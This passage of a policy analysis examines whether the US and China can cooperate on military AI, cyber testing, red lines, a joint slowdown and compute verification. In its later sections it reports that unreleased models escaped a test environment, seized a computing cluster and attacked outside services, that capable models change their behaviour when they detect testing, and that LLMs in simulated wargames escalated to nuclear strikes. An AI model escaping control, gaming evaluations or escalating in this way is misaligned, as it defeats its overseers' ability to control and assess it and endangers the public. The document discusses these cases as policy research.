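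The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a government could hack faster and more cheaply by breaking this promise, whereas Moscow gained very little by leaving a missile unlocked. The NCSC says that today's attack software is easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be stealthier. Even a victim who recognised an AI agent at work couldn't tell whether an officer abroad had approved each step. Trump and Xi's understanding about human involvement may not cover a quiet break-in at a power company, because Bessent described it as applying to "major" military operations.

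### Why hacking tests are harder to share than warnings

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Applied to hacking, the two plans involve very different disclosures.

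A warning can be narrow. The FBI's December notice listed about 100 internet addresses linked to attacks, described how the attackers behaved and recommended defences. Anyone in China could read it. A private warning may reveal more, because the recipient might work out how the sender learned of an attack, but the sender can leave out details. The information also goes out of date quickly because attackers change addresses.

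A hacking test measures a capability that both governments want. Suppose an American model breaks into 14 of 20 simulated power-grid controllers but only 3 of 20 simulated banking systems. If Washington shared those results, Beijing would learn which of its own systems needed urgent protection and where American AI was still weak. Sharing the test itself could be worse, because a developer can train a model on the simulated targets and use the automatic scoring to reward it for successful attacks. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* notes that the ability to find flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

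Testers could share some of their methods more safely, such as how to isolate a model from the internet or check whether it has seen the answers before. These methods make results more reliable without revealing them. Even so, each side will wonder why the other is asking. Chinese officials can read arguments like that of Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who said in July that AI talks would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (reported in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

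## Can rivals agree limits on military AI?

The leaders of the United States and China have jointly endorsed one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. An American cabinet member says they have since agreed on something much broader. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on military AI that would require it to give up an advantage it wanted.

### What the leaders have said

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same phrase in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the statement an important step on AI risk (*On the Record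 Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Human control was already American policy, but the United States Institute of Peace notes that China had never made such a statement before.

The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, although both governments put it in a paragraph about AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) added the words "and not artificial intelligence", which is a fair reading of the context. The statement doesn't ban AI from nuclear command, although other writers have described it that way. A president could still order a launch after AI had detected incoming missiles, estimated where they would land and recommended a response, because a human would have made the decision.

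The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review had used stricter wording, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. About 60 governments endorsed similar language at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. The word "informing" matters because it would cover early-warning systems, where armed forces have more reason to use AI than at the moment of launch.

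The White House also reported that Biden and Xi had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese account leaves this out. Each government writes its own account, so the omission doesn't prove that Xi disagreed. Still, the United States would have trouble holding China to a statement it never published.

The accounts of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 differ much more. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also said in the interview that AI should not be autonomous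 in "major military actions", a narrower limit than one covering "any military decisions".

China's state news agency described something vaguer. In its report, reprinted as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own proposal and mentions neither armed forces nor an agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI.

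Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A missile strike on an airbase is presumably "major", but a drone attack on one truck may not be. A commander who orders a hundred drones to destroy any radar they find makes one decision, after which the drones make many more.

It is also unclear what a human must do to count as "involved". An officer who has to approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army says its analysts check targets independently.

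### Cheap promises and costly limits

Both governments can easily promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons because they would want to do so anyway. No leader wants software or a rogue officer to start a nuclear war without permission. Locks on warheads appealed to both Moscow and Washington for the same reason. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, neither side would gain by cheating, so the deal needs no inspectors.

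The Soviet Union went further towards automating nuclear launch than any other country is known to have. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an American attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker.

A promise can be useful even if it requires a government to give up little. Officials can cite it to argue against a reckless project at home, and it gives the two militaries a reason to discuss what control means in practice. But it is poor evidence of restraint in general, because a government that intended to automate all its other weapons could make the same promise.

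An army that accepted a limit on autonomous weapons might lose battles it could otherwise have won. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can choose its own target can carry on without the link.

A limit on drones that fire without human permission would be very hard to check. These drones can have the same airframe, camera and computer as drones that need permission. The difference may be a software setting, which engineers could change on thousands of drones the night before a war.

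Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast verifying limits on military AI with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can measure what an AI system will do in battle. Methods for examining a model's internal workings exist, but they are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

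Inspectors who could read all of a drone's code would know only what was installed on the day of the inspection. They would also learn how the drone recognised targets, and perhaps how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that everyone can see when a state has successfully armed itself. With autonomous weapons, the rival might not find out until the first battle, when it would be too late to punish the cheating by ending the deal.

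### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some agreements restrict how armed forces behave without limiting their weapons. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

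Under the agreement:

- ships keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, even when one is watching the other;
- crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships;
- aircraft do not stage mock attacks on ships or drop objects near them;
- ships use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do;
- each side normally gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft;
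- naval attachés exchange information about collisions, and the two sides meet every year to review how the rules are working.

Dangerous encounters became less common, although relations between the two governments were also improving. The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 seriously tested the rules, when well over a hundred American and Soviet ships gathered in the Mediterranean without a major clash. Even with the rules in place, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in February 1988, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

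The agreement was easy to monitor because the victim of a violation was there to see it. Crews could photograph an offending ship, and naval officers could then discuss the pictures at the annual meeting without involving politicians. Neither side had to explain how its weapons worked.

The United States and China have had a similar memorandum on air and sea encounters since 2014. Their militaries reviewed it in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also discussed it in Hawaii in May, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports.

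The US-China agreement on military encounters has a worse record than the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world and wanted the same protection as the American navy. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast and would like them to leave, so it has less reason to make their patrols safer.

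### Extending the rules to drones

The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a crew and applies only to "manned" aircraft, so it does not cover drones, which have already caused incidents. In December 2016 Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and kept it for five days. In March 2023 two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, and one of them then collided with it.

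Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021. It could require drones to keep their distance from crewed ships, avoid mock attacks and answer radio calls, with a human controller available on an agreed frequency. A rival could check compliance by watching how the drones behaved.

The comparison with crewed ships has limits. A captain who has behaved safely for years will probably do so next week, but a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, and a whole fleet can share the same fault. After an accident, one navy might say that engineers had fixed the problem, but the other would have no easy way to confirm it.

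A related proposal is to mark autonomous vehicles with a light, a painted sign or a radio signal, so that nearby crews can recognize them. It's easy to mark a boat as having nobody aboard, and others could often see if the mark was false. It's much harder to mark it as autonomous, because an operator could switch between remote control and autonomy several times a day. Marks could also make attacks more tempting, since sinking an empty boat kills nobody. But the lack of deaths may also keep a crisis smaller. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people over an unmanned aircraft.

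Governments could also notify each other of military AI tests. They already do this for some missile launches, and China told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Advance notice that fifty autonomous boats would exercise in a certain area could stop a nearby navy from mistaking them for an attack, though that navy could also use the information to send a spy ship. Tests in simulation would remain secret, but nearby forces couldn't mistake them for an attack.

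Exchanging doctrine (the rules and principles that guide armed forces) would reveal even less, because much of it is already public. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't always require a human to approve each target. China has proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features. American and Chinese officers could usefully compare how they would classify particular weapons, such as a drone that chooses its own targets but can be recalled by a commander.

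### What has come of the 2023 proposals

In 2023 OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. The participants came from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), who wrote up the proceedings, list hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests. They note that companies would have to carry out many of these measures because they build most of the models. They also argue that voluntary measures could start small and develop along with the technology, whereas states rarely accept limits without guarantees about their rivals.

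Leading AI companies have since done more than armed forces, routinely publishing descriptions of their models and the results of safety tests. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a civilian channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

That month the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The talks then went slowly. In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profil*, citing the South China Morning Post, blamed the slow pace on disagreements within the American administration. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit and the naval talks in Shanghai do not mention a signing.

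US and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communications. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they considered additional channels, and Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) adds that they wanted to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI. A hotline could still be useful after a drone accident, but the two sides don't appear to have agreed on any military measure specific to AI.

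Military channels also tend to close when relations are bad. Beijing suspended high-level contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart days after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The annual naval reviews under the 1972 agreement lasted longer partly because both navies thought the reviews made them safer, whereas Beijing has often withheld military talks in protest.

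### The four tests

Nuclear command, autonomous weapons and decision support (AI that analyses information and recommends actions to commanders) give very different answers to the four tests.

| Use of AI | Shared harm | Reward for cheating | What cooperation could reveal | Ease of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Very high, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation | Very small for the launch decision, larger for faster warning | Nothing if states only make a promise, a lot if they describe their warning systems | High for principles, low for engineering |
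| Autonomous weapons | Moderate, because accidents threaten both but each mainly fears the other's weapons | Large, and hard to detect before a war | Little under rules for encounters, targeting methods under inspection | High for rules and markings |
| Decision support | High in a crisis, when bad advice could lead both to escalate | Moderate to large, because faster planning can win battles | Military plans and intelligence sources | High for general lessons, low for testing on real plans |

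Nuclear command is the best place to start, although the existing promise covers the easiest part of it. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI helps sort incoming information, according to Fujimoto and Benz. American officials also believe China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide. A human with a few minutes and a single AI-generated assessment may have little real control over the decision.

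The two governments could agree that no leader should receive a recommendation to launch unless two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, had detected an attack. Neither would have to reveal where its sensors were or how well they worked. They couldn't check each other's compliance, but each would have good reason to follow the rule. The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be a natural place to discuss it, though other subjects may come first because New START expired in February 2026.

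Decision support gets less attention than armed drones, but its mistakes can reach much higher levels of command. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. The models could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model simulated the consequences. All five showed some tendency to escalate. Violent actions were rarer than peaceful ones, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attacks. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, which better reasoning did not eliminate.

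These models are now old, and no competent military would put an ordinary chatbot in command of an army. But the experiments involve imaginary countries and no military secrets, so Chinese and American researchers could jointly repeat them with current models. They could learn which kinds of prompt or missing information tend to make a model escalate, without either side having to reveal which systems its commanders use.

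Rivals are much less likely to agree to a binding limit on AI decision support. Inspectors would have to see which advice commanders received and when they followed it, and those records would reveal how a country planned to fight.

### Would a state give up a decisive advantage?

Sceptics argue that states will accept rules of good behaviour but will not give up a weapon that might win a war. France's defence ethics committee, which Shoker and colleagues cite, advised continuing research on autonomous weapons, partly to counter an enemy's. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

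Sceptics have some historical support. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety. Germany joined the agreement but soon abandoned the rule in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Submarines were far less useful if they had to surface and give warning. An autonomous drone would similarly be less useful if it had to wait for permission over a jammed radio link.

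But states have sometimes limited potentially decisive weapons when they doubted they would win a race to build them. One day after signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. An effective defence could in theory have let one side attack first and survive the retaliation. Each also feared an expensive competition that would leave it no safer. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

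The missile defence precedent is only moderately encouraging for AI, because missile defences needed enormous radars that satellites could see. The sceptics are probably right about autonomous weapons for now, since the rewards for cheating are large and nobody can reliably check the software. Their case is weaker for nuclear launch decisions and dangerous encounters at sea, where a state gives up little by showing restraint and could be badly harmed by an accident.

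Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI, because governments are still deciding what they want from it, and that confidence-building measures should come first. But if governments wait, armed forces will be less willing to accept limits once they have bought autonomous weapons in large numbers and built their war plans around them.

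## Can rivals cooperate to keep advanced AI under human control?

An AI system that escaped its operators' control could harm the country that built it as well as that country's rivals, so loss of control looks like an unusually good subject for cooperation. No rival government wants an AI system that nobody can stop, though each might want autonomous weapons or secret access to another's power grid.

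The danger has also become less hypothetical. According to IFP, an American think tank, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists later or similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, so both American and Chinese laboratories have the problem. But the incidents did little damage, and a sceptical official could conclude that engineers will fix the fault.

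### Why a shared danger still divides rivals

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race could end with a rival getting ahead, with a war, or with humans losing control. Only the loss of control is a new risk, and governments have no experience of AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Researchers also disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

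A small disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe can reverse a government's decision to cheat on a joint slowdown. Suppose, as an invented example, that cheating would bring a country a benefit of 20 but raise the chance of a catastrophe that would do it 1,000 in harm. Cheating is worthwhile if it raises that chance by less than 2 percentage points. A leader who thinks it adds 1 point will cheat, and one who thinks it adds 5 will not, even though they agree on how bad the catastrophe would be.

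A government that takes the danger seriously may still want to race if it thinks its rival would be more careless. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for slowing down but also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and Anthropic likewise says democracies must lead. Beijing may have the same worry about the United States. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party trusts its own laboratories and mostly fears an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This inference about the party's thinking is plausible, and if it's right, each side would support more caution as long as the other side did most of it.

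### What the two governments have said

Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, as he had at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body. In Shenzhen he also urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Donald Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026) and promised to resist "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). In September, Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited China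 when he opposed a moratorium (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026).

Trump and Xi differ less on AI than their speeches suggest. Trump's administration reviews powerful American models before release under a nominally voluntary scheme, and it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Xi called for cooperation but committed China to nothing specific, and he spent much of the week promoting wider use of AI.

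Shortly before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster set two conditions for discussing AI with Washington. The two sides should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks American investigations and new state laws already meet much of the second condition. The first is harder to meet, partly because Chinese writers define "loss of control" in several ways.

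### Three levels of ambition

The two countries could share research on making AI safe, agree on red lines that no AI system should cross, or slow down together. The more ambitious the option, the worse it does on the four tests.

| Level | Shared harm | Reward for cheating | What cooperation could reveal | Ease of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | High, since one careless laboratory endangers everyone | Small, because a country that only takes still becomes safer | Training methods, if they are hard to separate from the safety work | High for papers, lower for practical skill |
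| Red lines | High, if both believe in the danger | Moderate for most lines, large for a limit on self-improvement | Test results that show what a model can do | Easy to write down, hard to turn into a test |
| Slowing together | High, though each may fear falling behind more | Potentially decisive | Chip stocks, data centres and military computing | Low, because both sides must trust the monitoring equipment |

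AI safety research resembles the idea of a nuclear lock, which the United States was willing to describe publicly because it was safer if the Soviet Union had locks too. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest work on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and on controlling models. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing even if China didn't do the same, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide.

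That argument is strong for methods that only make a model safer, but some methods also make it more useful. Publishing a method doesn't ensure that anyone adopts it, either. A company that has to spend a month and a large share of its computing power on a safety technique may skip it if a competitor is about to release a model.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of leading researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines:

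- no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- none should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

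Participants at a later meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that governments could verify. They were right, because the Beijing list is much easier to endorse than to apply. The word "unduly" is vague, and a company could satisfy the first red line by having an employee approve each improvement without understanding it.

Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code to filter training data, which has been routine for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involved or able to follow the process. An agreement would have to set a limit between them, and a limit that seemed cautious in 2024 might forbid much of what laboratories do now.

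The fifth line is probably the most important and the hardest to check. Rendall and colleagues note that the most capable models can often tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour, so a model could pass a joint test and still cross a line later. The BWC protocol is a warning because it failed after nearly all its negotiators had agreed on what to prohibit.

Washington and Beijing could start with a much narrower definition. The Center for American Progress suggests that they try to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat", a phrase used by the state broadcaster. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital would surely qualify. The two governments could agree that a company must stop such a system, whatever they thought of each other's models. That agreement would offer less guidance on a system that could cause such harm but has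 not done so.

### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually attracted more than 1,300 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when or how to slow down. They worried about AI taking over the research that produces better AI, which could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

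IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found decent evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and the research organisation METR estimates that AI will be doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But it was less clear that automation had sped up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements suggested that it had, while the research group Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August.

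IFP would therefore make a slowdown conditional. Governments would first set a threshold by deciding which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If a company crossed it, governments would encourage the company to move staff and computing into safety work or new uses for existing models. This would preserve many of AI's benefits, but governments would have to choose the threshold before anyone knows exactly what to measure.

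In September, Amodei (2026) made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough to reveal problems that earlier ones did not have.

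In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for American legislation:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally;
- government agencies or licensed testers examine the models;
- every frontier company admits embedded evaluators;
- a company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors;
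- the frontier advances at a limited pace, for example through a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would also let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. But he opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

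### Objections to the slowdown

Some critics distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside the company. A rule that benefits the leading company may still be good, but the conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to write it.

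Others think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

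Lifland's more basic objection is that America's lead over China is too short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the lead would allow. With a hypothetical nine-month lead, the United States could spend at most nine months on extra caution before China caught up. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have it resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

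Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei's measures make sense if the problem needs months of extra work, but only an international agreement could provide the time if it needs a decade.

Bessent's objection that China won't pause is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a joint slowdown, in which each side would stop only if it could see the other stopping. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. But neither government would rely on that judgement for its security, so each would want a way to check on the other.

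### What the two sides would have to check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing but let people keep using existing models. To police the agreement, each side would have to account for the other's chips, find its data centres and know what the chips were doing.

Very few factories make advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing machines. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow the sales records to a registered data centre. Chips could also help confirm their location by answering signals from computers in known places. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Barnett proposes requiring this mechanism in the next generation of chips. The mechanism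 would not find chips that smugglers have already moved or governments have stockpiled.

**Data centres.** Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Satellite images, power connections and purchase records can reveal many of them without anyone going inside. States would then move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored sites. Military data centres would be difficult to monitor because a government might refuse to let a rival inspect one even if it contained no forbidden project.

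**Training runs.** Monitors would have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. Thousands of chips training one large model exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering users' questions can work in small groups. A device on the network cables could measure this traffic without reading it. For stronger evidence, a developer could record digital fingerprints of the model at intervals, and inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the training on a sealed machine to see whether the results matched. If neither side trusted the monitors, both could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but this would also stop any useful work the chips had been doing.

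The methods for counting chips and finding large buildings mostly exist. Methods for checking what a chip is doing are still prototypes, and Barnett says they must be able to withstand attacks by a state. IFP's recommendations, which include test facilities, prize competitions and a first fully verifiable data centre, show how much remains to be done. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. That is true if the technology works, but each country would first have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

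### Could the chance to check disappear?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. This could happen, for example, if the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model keeps falling.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a forbidden run of that length would need roughly 29,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A violator could therefore build an equally capable model with about 1,070 chips after three years at the slowest rate, or about 480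 chips after one year at the fastest.

A cheat might also split the work among many small sites. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across distant clusters. Negotiators could lower the limits, but that would require monitoring far more places. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and interview researchers to check compliance. Such restrictions might work while few people can advance the field, but they would be far less effective once AI did the research.

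A dangerous model that already exists is even harder to control. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run the finished version. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

Barnett admits that no one knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and steering small customers towards cloud services instead of selling them hardware. These steps have smaller drawbacks than a slowdown, but steering customers to the cloud would give more power to a few large companies, some of which are also leading the race.

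Barnett's argument is most convincing about model weights and hidden chips, because neither is easy to recover, and less convincing about politics. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, and that leaders might do the same for AI if they feared a catastrophe enough. But it would be much harder to keep inspectors in an AI data centre from learning how to build better systems than it was to let them count missiles without learning how to build better ones.

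### Chip controls as leverage and obstacle

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that this access was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could catch up. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful and the US government more bargaining power.

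The United States could, for example, offer China more chips if China placed them in monitored data centres. It already loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the most advanced, in January 2026, when it moved exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Licences for these exports could in principle require checks on the chips' location.

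China may not want chips on those terms. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in another chip, after American politicians had proposed tracking exported chips. Pakistani officials similarly feared that an American nuclear lock would contain a kill switch. Monitoring hardware that China and the United States had both designed and tested might be more acceptable, but it would take longer to build.

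The controls make an agreement harder in other ways. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back, and could easily see a proposed slowdown the same way. A freeze would leave China in second place behind the United States. Controls also give smugglers a reason to move chips without records, and inspectors would struggle to find those chips. They give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, although restrictions on manufacturing machines may delay it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum story behind the controls, in which the first to build AI with human-level abilities wins.

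Washington can't get the full benefit of its chip controls as both a permanent barrier and something to trade. Allies have less reason to enforce their own controls if US officials seem ready to give theirs up for a trade deal, but Beijing has nothing to gain by cooperating if those officials rule out any relaxation. A limited offer to relax the controls, tied to verification, would be the most useful compromise, but there is little sign of one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip restrictions remained in dispute when the two leaders met in November and that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

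### Reassuring a rival without a deal

If no agreement is possible, the United States could try to make China less afraid of losing the AI race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They aim to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first, and they note that the same fear could also lead a rival to develop AI more recklessly. They do not propose that the United States slow its own AI development.

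A promise alone would achieve little, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Patell and Guest look for promises that would be hard to break. A president could stake the country's reputation on a public commitment, or the government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide its AI models. It could also change who controls the most powerful systems and how officials may use them. More speculative measures would physically prevent the United States from using certain capabilities.

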